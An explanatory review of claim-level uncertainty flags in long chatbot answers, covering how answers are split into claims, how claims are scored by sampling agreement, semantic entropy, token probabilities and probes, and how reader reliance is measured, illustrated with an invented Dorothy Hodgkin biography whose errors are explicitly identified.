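# Claim-level uncertainty flags in long chatbot answers and their effect on readers

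## What a claim flag is and how its effect on readers is measured

A claim flag is a visible sign, such as a highlight or a label, that marks one statement in a chatbot's answer as doubtful. Long chatbot answers tend to mix correct and wrong details in equally fluent prose, so researchers have built interfaces that try to show readers which details are probably wrong.

Take an invented answer to a request for a short biography of the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin:

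> Dorothy Hodgkin (born in Cairo in 1910, died in 1994) studied chemistry at Somerville College, Oxford, and took her doctorate at Imperial College London. She worked out the structures of penicillin and vitamin B12, received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1962, and published the structure of insulin in 1969.

The text gets two details wrong. Hodgkin actually earned her doctorate at Cambridge, and she won the Nobel Prize in 1964, not 1962. The wrong year is easy to believe because the 1962 prize went to two other crystallographers. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false by itself, and by a fairly natural count this text contains ten claims, eight true and two false.

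Suppose the chatbot adds an answer-level signal, meaning one confidence score or expression of doubt for the whole answer, and the score is 80%. The score is accurate in the sense that exactly 80% of the claims are true, but the reader can't tell from it which two of the ten are wrong, and there are 45 possible pairs. With flags on the doctorate and the prize year, the reader would have two claims to look up. The score is also ambiguous. It could mean that eight claims in ten are right, or that the whole text has an 80% chance of containing no error. These are very different. If each of the ten claims independently had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be about 11%.

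Real chatbot biographies also mix supported and unsupported facts. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people break biographies from three systems of the time into single facts and check each one against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 facts in 155 words, and Wikipedia supported 58% of the facts. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences combined supported and unsupported facts. A single score for such a sentence would hide which facts were supported, which is the reason for working with claims. We can infer little about current models from these 2023 error rates.

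### From the answer to the checked claim

The process has five steps: split, score, flag, read and check. Splitting turns the answer into a list of claims. Scoring gives each claim a claim score, which is a number for how likely it is to be false or unsupported. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) describes scoring as a function that takes the user's question, one claim and an uncertainty estimation method, and returns a number for that claim alone.

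The number can come from the model itself, commonly from sampling agreement, which is how much the model's repeated answers agree about a claim. If the chatbot writes Hodgkin's biography ten times and gives 1964 in eight of them, the claim about 1962 looks doubtful. Semantic entropy, a related measure, captures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning, so two wordings of the same date count as one answer. The number can also come from a source check, which compares the claim with documents found by search or supplied to the system.

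Flagging then turns scores into signs on the page, usually by applying a threshold. Three rates measure how accurate the flags are. Recall is the share of false claims that are flagged, precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that are flagged. An unflagged claim is one without a sign in an answer where other claims have one. In the Hodgkin example, a system that flagged only the prize year would leave the false doctorate unflagged.

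A reader who sees a flag may accept the claim, reject it, look it up or ignore the flag. In their work on *U-Lens*, an interface for handling doubtful passages in long answers, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 regular chatbot users to mark whatever seemed doubtful in such answers and to explain their thinking as they read. The participants left some of the passages they had marked unchecked, because little depended on them or because checking would take too long. This is sensible, and it means that even a good flag may not lead a reader to check the claim.

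### Uncertainty, factuality and support

Interfaces label their flags as showing "uncertainty", "factuality" or "support", often as if these meant the same thing. Uncertainty here means the model's lack of confidence in a claim, to the extent that its outputs or internal signals reveal it. Factuality is whether the claim is true, and support is whether a given source backs it.

A claim's truth, its uncertainty and its support from a source don't always match, as Hodgkin's biography shows. The model might name Imperial College in all ten samples, which would give a false claim low uncertainty. If the samples were split between Cairo and Khartoum as her birthplace, the true claim that she was born in Cairo would have high uncertainty. The claim about insulin is true, but an encyclopedia article from 1965 could not support it. An inaccurate web page could support the false claim about 1962.

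*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) reports that wrong answers generally come with more uncertainty, though some come with little, and some correct answers come with a lot. Errors that stem from wrong information inside the model usually come with low uncertainty, so a flag based on the model's doubt is likely to miss them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls such confident errors "honest mistakes" and proposes to address them by improving the model's knowledge rather than how it expresses doubt.

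Researchers have often failed to distinguish detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 23% treated the two as different tasks. Of the 24 first authors who answered a survey for the paper, 23 said that researchers should distinguish them, and four said that their own work had done so. Kim and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, because a confidently stated mistake gives the reader no cue to check it. The distinction seems to matter in practice, because in their tests existing detection methods picked out responses to questions on which the model openly expressed doubt more readily than confident errors. A flag built on such a method would tend to appear where the model openly expressed doubt, which is where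 readers need it least.

Support is also an imperfect measure. Min and colleagues chose it over truth because sources conflict and users differ in which ones they trust. They examined 30 unsupported claims from a search-based chatbot. About a quarter were missing from the relevant Wikipedia page, though a reader would expect the page to mention them if they were true. One of these, that a Korean actor had given money to charities, may well be true. In one other case, Wikipedia contradicted itself. *HalluLens* (2025) adds that a model can reproduce its training data faithfully and still state something false because the world has changed since.

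The U-Lens score shows how one interface can combine all three notions. Mei and colleagues took about 7,000 pieces of text from 150 chatbot answers and had a second model with web search label each piece as supported or not. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts this label from signals recorded while the chatbot was writing. When in use, the interface does not search the web. It ranks pieces of text by one minus the predicted probability of support and presents this as "uncertainty". The score therefore uses signs of the model's uncertainty to predict support on the web, while the reader presumably wants to know whether the text is true. Mei and colleagues say that the score is for deciding what to inspect, not for judging factuality. Readers may interpret a highlight differently, since "uncertain" suggests that the model had low confidence and "low support" suggests that somebody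 searched and found nothing.

### What studies of readers count

The most direct measure is the shares of true and false claims that readers accept, in studies where the researchers know which claims are true. Over-reliance is accepting a system's claims or advice when they are wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting them when they are right. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct claims or advice and rejecting incorrect ones.

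A single agreement score does not separate agreement with correct answers from agreement with incorrect ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), each participant saw eight medical answers, four correct and four incorrect. Someone who agreed with all eight would have perfect agreement and 50% accuracy. As Villavicencio and colleagues note, more agreement is therefore desirable only where the AI is right.

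A stricter way to measure reliance is to have people answer each question twice, before and after seeing the model's advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) used this design in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They counted only cases in which the first answer differed from the advice because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also stresses, nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed to begin with. Their appropriate reliance ratio is the rate at which people switched to advice that would improve their answer, divided by the rate at which they switched to advice that would not. A value above 1 means that people follow good advice more readily than bad.

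Measuring how often readers abandon their first answer works well for puzzles and estimates. It works less well for long factual answers, because readers often have no first answer. Most readers, for example, have no opinion about where Dorothy Hodgkin took her doctorate. A study of claim flags will often have to rely on acceptance rates alone.

Researchers also record checking behaviour. Villavicencio and colleagues logged clicks on links and web searches, timed each question and asked participants which sources they had used. Such records are hard to interpret alone because fewer searches could mean either that readers chose better which claims to check or that they relied on the marks instead of checking. Only a record of which claims they checked can distinguish these explanations. Searching also doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. One participant reported verifying carefully and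 feeling very confident but got half of the two-option questions right, the score expected from guessing.

Other measures are readers' ratings of trust, confidence and ease. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do and Weisz, 2024) compared several designs with 104 people. Participants preferred phrases coloured by factuality score, found answers in that form easy to validate and trusted them more than plain text. These findings show what people like, but not whether anyone caught an error. A reader of Hodgkin's biography might see a colour on the prize year, look it up, correct it and come away feeling that checking was easy and the system trustworthy, even though the false doctorate is still there. Higher trust is an improvement only if the text deserved more trust than it was getting, which the rating doesn't measure. In some of Bo and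 colleagues' comparisons, confidence even rose more after participants had made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice.

### Better judgment or more caution

Suppose a study finds that adding flags lowers readers' acceptance of false claims from 60% to 50%, but also lowers their acceptance of true claims from 90% to 80%. The flags may have made readers more suspicious of all claims rather than better at spotting false ones.

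Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments, separates the two possibilities. It assumes that every claim gives the reader some impression of being true, that true claims give a stronger impression on average, and that the reader accepts whatever exceeds a personal cut-off. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions of true and false claims. The cut-off, written c, expresses general caution. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the same scheme to people who take advice from an AI. (They call the acceptance of incorrect advice a "false alarm", which is not the false-alarm rate of flags defined above.)

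With H for the share of true claims accepted and F for the share of false claims accepted,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A negative c means a tendency to accept.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted (H) | 90% | 80% |
| False claims accepted (F) | 60% | 50% |
| H minus F | 30 points | 30 points |
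| H divided by F | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| Caution (c) | −0.77 | −0.42 |

The readers became more cautious, and d′ fell. The plain difference is unchanged, and the ratio, which has the same form as the one Bo and colleagues use, improves slightly. d′ falls because a drop from 90% to 80% takes a larger shift along the bell curve than a drop from 60% to 50%. A reader who had only raised the cut-off until they accepted half of the false claims would still have accepted about 85% of the true ones, rather than 80%. The exact size of the drop in d′ depends on assuming bell curves with equal spread, so the safer conclusion is that these readers tell true from false no better than before.

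In a text of 100 claims, 80 of them true, the flags would lead the reader to reject two false claims but also eight true ones. Correct judgments would fall from 80 to 74. That could still be worthwhile in, say, a drug leaflet, where believing a false statement may do more than four times the harm of doubting a true one. However, a general warning at the top of the page could have much the same effect.

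Misinformation researchers have already run into this problem. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, discuss a popular online game meant to help players recognise false headlines. Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing. Two of the three researchers reanalysed the data, measuring discrimination and caution separately. In all but two of the experiments, players became more sceptical of headlines in general but no better at telling true ones from false ones. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of about 194,000 participants, accordingly reports discernment and scepticism separately.

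Making people more cautious can also be the wrong remedy. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, which ranged from skin cancer diagnosis to fake hotel reviews, people who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time. They needed to get better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and, on the whole, to resist advice less.

All of this is harder to measure in small studies, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, and a reader who judges only four false claims can easily reject all of them. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so this reader counts as having accepted 10%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction to judgments of whether a teammate is human. With so few claims per person, one decision changes the result a lot.

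An overall acceptance rate can also hide what happens to unflagged claims. Suppose that half of the false claims carry a flag, and that readers accept 30% of the flagged ones and 70% of the unflagged ones. Overall, they accept 50% of false claims, the same as in the table and less than the 60% they accept when answers have no flags. But they now accept 70% of the false claims that the system missed, up from 60%.

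## Splitting a long answer into claims

Splitting is easiest to follow on one dense sentence. Suppose that another invented answer about Dorothy Hodgkin, this time with the right prize year, contains this sentence:

> A gifted teacher, she taught the future prime minister Margaret Thatcher at Somerville in the 1940s, and she won the Nobel Prize in 1964 because she had worked out the structure of insulin.

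The details are true, but the claim that Hodgkin won the Nobel Prize because she worked out the structure of insulin is false. She taught Thatcher, who studied chemistry at Somerville in the 1940s. She won the prize in 1964 and did work out the structure of insulin, but she published that structure in 1969, so it can't be the reason she won.

The splitting usually falls to a language model with a written prompt. It first looks for statements that somebody could check. "A gifted teacher" is an opinion, so it drops out. The model then breaks the rest into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information, and restores whatever context they lost on the way. "She" becomes a name, and "the Nobel Prize" becomes the prize in chemistry. One possible result is this list:

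1. Dorothy Hodgkin taught Margaret Thatcher.
2. Hodgkin taught Thatcher at Somerville College, Oxford.
3. Hodgkin taught Thatcher in the 1940s.
4. Thatcher later became prime minister.
5. Hodgkin won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
6. Hodgkin won the prize in 1964.
7. Hodgkin worked out the structure of insulin.
8. Hodgkin won the prize because she had worked out the structure of insulin.

Finally, the system records which words of the original each claim came from, so that a flag can appear in the right place.

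### How small a claim should be

Min and colleagues brought this kind of splitting to long chatbot answers with FActScore, borrowing the idea of small content units from research on summaries. Their program cut each biography into sentences and had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, break each sentence into atomic facts. Sentences written by ChatGPT yielded 4.4 facts on average. The human experts who revised the lists split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so they found the model's splits too fine more often than too coarse. One sentence about the television appearances of the performer Ylona Garcia became eight facts. Two of them stated only that a programme was a TV show, and annotators marked these as irrelevant because they had found no support for the claim that Garcia appeared in either programme.

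Splitting an answer into claims has no obvious stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that a statement that California and New York banned plastic bags splits into one claim per state, but someone could go on to extract "California exists". Methods differ a lot in practice. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, cite a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the splitting method.

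How finely a system splits an answer affects every percentage it reports. The list above splits the Hodgkin sentence into eight claims, one of them false, so 88% of the claims are true. A coarser splitter might return three claims (the teaching, the prize and the reason for the prize), one of them false, so only 67% would be true. Recall, precision and false-alarm rates from two systems are hard to compare unless both split answers in the same way.

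A stricter format doesn't solve the problem. Some systems reduce each claim to a subject, a relation and an object, such as Hodgkin–taught–Thatcher, which leaves no place for the decade when this happened. *TriQua* (2026), which adds qualifiers to such triples, reports that an earlier system with strict triples did well on biographies but much worse on answers about more abstract subjects.

### Restoring context

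Replacing a pronoun with a name is sometimes not enough to identify the person a claim is about. Gunjal and Durrett give the example of the statement that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. If the claim identifies her only by name, a page about a different Ann Jansson can seem to confirm it, and the false claim goes unflagged.

One study tested how added context affects fact-checking, using 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. An automatic checker compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of all the namesakes, and a verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and drew on the right person's page. The checker got 68.7% of atomic facts right without added context, and between 73% and 76% once a model had added it. On the claims that humans had labelled unsupported, which flags are meant to catch,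 it got only 22.4% right without context and 38.8% at best with it. The people were chosen because they are easy to confuse, so the checker should do better on ordinary answers.

Adding too much context to a claim can also cause errors. In one of Gunjal and Durrett's examples, "The album was released in 2018" becomes a claim that the *compilation* album "Blackpink in Your Area" came out in 2018. If the evidence confirms the year but doesn't mention a compilation, the whole claim fails and the correct year is flagged. Gunjal and Durrett wrote artificial evidence that left out one added detail at a time, and found this problem in 1.7% of claims with a cautious rewriting prompt and 9.6% with a looser one.

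One proposal is to use "molecular facts", claims with just enough detail added to identify their subjects. Adding "rugby player" is better than adding the name of a former club, because more documents will confirm it. A language model first judges whether several people share the name, then adds a distinguishing detail. This method was slightly less accurate than simple rewriting (74.7% against 76.2%), but in a hand check of 25 claims, it kept 52% suitably short, compared with 16% for simple rewriting. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the method relies on the model's stored information about the people concerned, which may be wrong.

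They also prefer to test for missing context differently, by checking whether adding it changes the verdict. Suppose a podcast about electric cars mentions John Smith's support for government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete on its own, but a search may find that he opposes regulation of healthcare. When a model added all available context, the verdict changed for between 11.5% and 13.5% of claims across four splitting methods and two search engines. Some of those changes may only reflect different search results, but about one claim in eight is a lot if each wrong verdict can put a flag on a true statement or leave one off a false one.

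### Opinions and ambiguous sentences

Metropolitansky and Larson's splitter, Claimify, starts by removing unverifiable content. From a sentence about "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it keeps the figure but drops "mind blowing". It isn't always clear whether a sentence contains a factual claim. Three annotators who labelled 6,490 sentences on this question agreed only moderately in their first practice round (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and reached 0.72 after discussion and more practice.

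Claimify then looks for sentences with more than one reading. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" might mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. If the surrounding text shows which reading is meant, Claimify rewrites the sentence. If not, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. For example, it discarded the checkable statement that solar power emits no greenhouse gas because the same sentence contained a forecast for "10 years from now" and nothing indicated the current year.

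Discarding an ambiguous sentence is reasonable for an automatic fact-checker, since a verdict on the wrong reading is worse than none. In an interface with flags, however, the discarded sentence appears unmarked, just like a sentence that the system scored and found sound. Claimify labels discarded sentences internally, so a designer could show readers that the system had not assessed them.

### Finding the claim in the text again

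Rewriting a claim as a standalone sentence makes it easier to check but harder to find in the original answer. For example, the claim that Hodgkin taught Thatcher in the 1940s matches "she taught", "Margaret Thatcher" and "in the 1940s", which are separated by other words in the answer. *LAQuer* (2025), a method for tracing highlighted passages back to their sources, matches words and accepts spans with gaps like these.

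In *BALTO* (2026), a model copies out the erroneous words and a program searches for them in the answer, first for an exact match, then ignoring formatting, spaces and punctuation. If the false part can't be reliably isolated, the program marks the entire claim. BALTO uses these marks to train a model, but an interface with the same fallback would colour true words along with the false ones.

Claims also overlap. The first three claims about Hodgkin all need the words "she taught". Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, had a language model mark the start and end of every claim in answers to about 20,000 prompts. They tried a standard tagger that can't produce overlapping spans, and only 4.6% of the spans it proposed matched a marked one. A detector that allows overlaps found 97% of the marked spans, and 86% of its proposals were correct. But the shared text only had to make up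 30% of the two spans combined to count as a match, so a ten-word highlight around a three-word claim would qualify. That may be enough for scoring, but a reader would see seven extra words highlighted.

### Which unit to flag

A designer could avoid much of this by flagging whole sentences, which are easy to find and need no rewriting. A designer could also flag single words, for which many models already produce probabilities. The table shows what happens to the false "because" in the Hodgkin sentence under each choice.

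| Unit | What carries the flag | What the flag hides |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "because" | Which statement is in doubt |
| Phrase | "the structure of insulin" | Whether she never worked it out, or it wasn't the reason |
| Claim | Everything from "she won" to "insulin" | That the prize, its year and the insulin work are all true |
| Sentence | The whole sentence | Which of the eight claims is doubtful |
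| Relation between claims | The link between prize and insulin | Whether each linked claim is true by itself |

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a sentence that calls Marie Curie a Polish physicist and dates her Nobel Prize to 1901, although she won her physics prize in 1903. Scoring each word separately gives "physicist" moderate uncertainty, even though it is correct, because other words could have appeared in its place. The sentence as a whole scores 0.52. Scoring by phrase gives 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901". The year is not a statement by itself, but a reader can easily work out which statement it belongs to, which would be harder if the flagged word were "because".

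Sentences are also a poor substitute for claims. In the same tests, splitting at sentence boundaries recovered only 48% of the claim spans. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared scoring methods across several models in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* and found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

Splitters lose relations more easily than any other unit. A splitter that stopped after the seventh claim about Hodgkin would return seven true claims, so a false sentence would reach the reader without a flag. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) treats this as a central risk of splitting. It proposes gathering evidence for the pieces (who, what, when and so on) but scoring that evidence against the full original claim.

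U-Lens's interviewees doubted links between statements as well as single details, and the system handles relations separately. Mei and colleagues have a language model look for tension within the text. Each case must fit in one continuous stretch and contain at least two pieces quoted word for word. The insulin link would qualify if the answer gave the date 1969 nearby. Without that date, the sentence has no internal tension to detect. The score on a relation expresses the model's confidence that a tension exists, whereas the other U-Lens scores estimate support.

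### How splitting errors reach the reader

A claim that the splitter misses cannot carry a flag. Metropolitansky and Larson measured such omissions on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. A language model broke each sentence into pieces of information and judged which of them the extracted claims covered. Claimify covered 87.6% of the checkable pieces, an older method called DnD covered 92.2%, and another called VeriScore covered 56.1%. But about 11% of DnD's claims did not follow from the text, against 1% for Claimify and VeriScore, and DnD also turned about 80% of the uncheckable pieces into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson developed Claimify themselves, but when they reviewed 80 sentences by hand, they agreed with 97% of the model's coverage labels.

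These omissions lower the share of an answer's false claims that readers see flagged. Suppose a scoring method flags 70% of the false claims it receives, and splitters miss false claims as often as true ones. About 61% of the false claims in the answer would then be flagged with Claimify's coverage, and 39% with VeriScore's. Recall measured only on extracted claims would be 70% in both cases.

*VetScore* (2026), which presents a fact-checking system for veterinary answers, checked 120 text segments by hand and found splitting problems in 11. Five had shifted slightly in meaning, three were not fully split, two contained an unresolved pronoun, and one produced an uninformative claim. There were no omissions. Correcting the faulty splits changed the scores of the affected segments by only 0.07 on average. This small change is reassuring for a score that averages over many claims, but less so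 for flags, since a reader may look at a claim that was split badly.

*MedRAGChecker* (2026) examined 50 sets of claims from biomedical answers and found too much splitting in 12, too little in eight and invented claims in three. In one case, the splitter added a preference for one type of blood-pressure drug over another, which the answer had not stated. A source check would probably find no support for such a claim, but the resulting flag would have no text to mark, or would mark text that means something else. *MedRAGChecker* describes too little splitting as fairly harmless because a checker can still assess the merged claim. But in the error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), multi-part claims that were not split often passed on evidence for only some of their parts.

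The splitter may even correct an error that should have been flagged. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, altered a year in the biographies of 176 well-known people and had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, split them into claims. When the prompt invited corrections, 108 of the 170 claims with a year gave the original year instead of the altered one. With a neutral prompt, only 4 of 186 did. If the same thing happened to the earlier Hodgkin biography, the false 1962 would become 1964 in the list of claims, a source check would confirm 1964, and the reader would still see 1962 without a flag. Yen tested one model and did not measure the effect on later verdicts, but the problem appears easy to fix, since a prompt instructing the model to use only the passage removed nearly all of these corrections.

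## Scoring claims from the model's own samples, probabilities and internal states

A system can score a claim without looking anything up. It can have the model answer again and compare the answers, use the probabilities the model gave to its own words, or use the numbers the model computed internally while writing. All three methods measure the model, so they help a reader only if the model's false claims come with more measurable doubt than its true ones.

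Most of the studies below report accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Comparing repeated answers

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) scored each sentence of an answer by how well it agreed with other answers sampled from the same model. They reasoned that a model tends to repeat facts it has learned, while invented details tend to change from one answer to the next.

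The system starts with the answer that the user will read. It then gives the model the same prompt 20 more times, with a setting that makes the output more varied. For each sentence of the original answer, a language model reads one of the 20 samples and answers yes or no to the question whether that sample supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over all samples:

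S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Here N is the number of samples and each x is the result for one of them. The score runs from 0, when every sample supports the sentence, to 1, when none does. The same calculation works for claims. Suppose 12 of 20 new biographies date Hodgkin's Nobel Prize to 1964 and the other eight to 1962. The claim that she won in 1964 would score 0.4, and the claim that she won in 1962 would score 0.6.

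A sample that doesn't mention a claim also counts as a no. Most short biographies of Hodgkin would probably leave out Margaret Thatcher, and each would count against the true claim that Hodgkin taught her. Another version of SelfCheckGPT uses a smaller model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another. This version drops the "neutral" verdict, so the score for a sample that omits the claim depends on which of the two remaining verdicts is more likely.

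Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. People labelled all 1,908 sentences and found inaccuracies in 73% of them. SelfCheckGPT found the inaccurate sentences better than scores based on the model's word probabilities did, and it also works with chatbots that return only text. However, the high error rate reflects the age of the test, and a method that works when most sentences are wrong may do less well when few are.

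### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, applied semantic entropy to both short and long answers. The system samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second model judges. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" would form one group. The semantic entropy is then

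SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where the sum runs over the groups and p(c) is the probability of group c. If the model's word probabilities are available, they supply p(c). If not, p(c) is simply the share of answers in the group, and this version performed about as well.

Suppose that a system asks ten times in which year Hodgkin won the Nobel Prize. Six answers give 1964, three give 1962 and one gives 1960:

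−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Ten different answers would give 2.30 nats, while ten identical answers would give 0, even if all ten were "1962".

This number describes the question, so it is the same whether the biography gives the right year or the wrong one. SelfCheckGPT's average does differ, at 0.4 for 1964 and 0.7 for 1962. Farquhar and colleagues add the original claim to the sampled answers before computing the entropy, but this changes little. In the example, a biography with 1964 would get 0.86 nats and one with 1962 would get 0.92. A flag based on semantic entropy is therefore best read as a warning that the model's answers on this point vary.

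Long answers need extra steps. If a system simply regenerates a sentence of a biography, the new sentence may be about the person's family instead of their profession, and the difference would look like doubt. Farquhar and colleagues therefore work through questions:

1. A language model lists the claims in the answer.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
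3. The original model gives three new short answers to each question.
4. The system groups these answers and the original claim by meaning, and computes the entropy for each question.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim score.

This takes 18 new answers per claim, or 180 for the ten-claim Hodgkin biography and about 630 for the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied, which have about 35 facts each. Farquhar and colleagues say that most of the procedure's errors come from badly aimed questions. The system can also group answers wrongly. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the year and others the full date. The system put them in different groups, which made a correct answer look doubtful.

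On short answers, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets. Three alternatives, including asking the model whether its own answer was true, reached 0.69 or 0.70. The much smaller test on long answers used 150 claims, 45 of them false, from GPT-4 biographies of 21 people with little written about them online. Semantic entropy again beat asking the model directly, but a sample this small and narrow can't show how well it works on ordinary long answers.

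### Doubt about facts and doubt about wording

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Getting these probabilities takes no extra computation. The simplest way to score a claim's uncertainty is to multiply the probabilities of its tokens and subtract the result from 1.

A word can be improbable for reasons unrelated to the facts. Suppose a model has written "Hodgkin won the Nobel Prize in" and gives "Chemistry" a probability of 50%, "1964" 30%, "1962" 10% and "Stockholm" 10%. If it continues with "1964", the raw probability of 30% makes the year look doubtful, even though most of the other 70% went to "Chemistry" and "Stockholm", which don't conflict with 1964.

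Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish doubt about what to mention next, doubt about how to word it, and doubt about the fact itself. Only doubt about the fact matters for a flag. Their measure, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to isolate it. The system replaces the chosen word with each of its likeliest alternatives, normally ten. A small model then judges whether each altered text implies the original, contradicts it or does neither, and the system ignores the alternatives that do neither:

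CCP = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

For "1964" this gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, much higher than the raw 0.30. The method also removes uncertainty about wording. If the model splits its probability between "worked out" and "determined" for Hodgkin's work on insulin, both count as the same meaning, so the result stays close to 1. The claim score is 1 minus the product of the CCP values of the claim's words, with words like "the" and "in" counted as 1.

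In English biographies of famous people written by four models, CCP reached AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.71, and the raw probability reached 0.54 to 0.64. The labels came from FActScore's automatic check against Wikipedia, which agreed with human labels on only 77% of the 100 claims that people also labelled. On those 100 claims, measured against the human labels, CCP reached 0.78 and the Wikipedia check reached 0.72. It is surprising that a model's own probabilities could match a check against an encyclopedia, but 100 claims from one 2023 model are too few to show that source checks are unnecessary.

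CCP added only 3% to 8% to the time needed to write and score the biographies, not counting the time for splitting them into claims. But it needs the probabilities of alternative words, which many commercial services restrict. OpenAI's service returned only five alternatives per word, which may partly explain why CCP did worst on OpenAI's models, scoring 0.58 for GPT-3.5 in English and 0.56 for GPT-4 in Arabic.

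### Training a probe on internal states

While a model writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict from these numbers whether the text is false. Training it takes many labelled examples, but afterwards it can run while the model writes, without the model having to generate a second answer.

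Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates, citations and similar details, which they call entities. Their simplest probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

for each token, where h is the hidden state at one late layer, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. An entity gets the highest score of any of its tokens. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also makes small trained adjustments to the model that writes the answer. These can change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues add a penalty for such changes during training.

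The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for every entity in the training answers. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In texts with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities. Entities for which the search found too little information were also labelled as invented, so the probe learns to predict missing support rather than invention.

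Zhang and colleagues took the training labels for the scores in SPANUQ, their claim detector, from the model itself. They had it answer each of about 20,000 prompts once in the normal way and 20 more times with varied output. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether each of the 20 samples supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The label is the contradiction rate:

u = contradicting samples / (contradicting samples + supporting samples)

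Samples that don't address the claim don't count, which avoids SelfCheckGPT's problem with Margaret Thatcher. But u is 0 whether all 20 samples support the claim or only one does and the other 19 don't address it.

The probe learns to predict u from hidden states in the middle and later layers, where tests showed the strongest signal. In a biography of the actor John Derek, for example, it gave an invented birth name a score of 0.94 and correct details of his career a score of 0.03. Running the probe adds less than 3% to the time the model takes to write an answer. Because hidden states differ between models, each model needs its own SPANUQ probe. Preparing each one took about 40 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, three to nine hours of training and about $1,000 in fees for Claude's judgments.

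### Detection accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with older methods on the same answers. The table gives their results for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Perplexity and token entropy both summarise token probabilities. The first three numeric columns are AUROCs, and the last is recall on long factual answers at a 10% false-alarm rate.

| Method | Short trivia answers | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Recall, long factual answers |
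|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 30% |
| Token entropy | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 72% |

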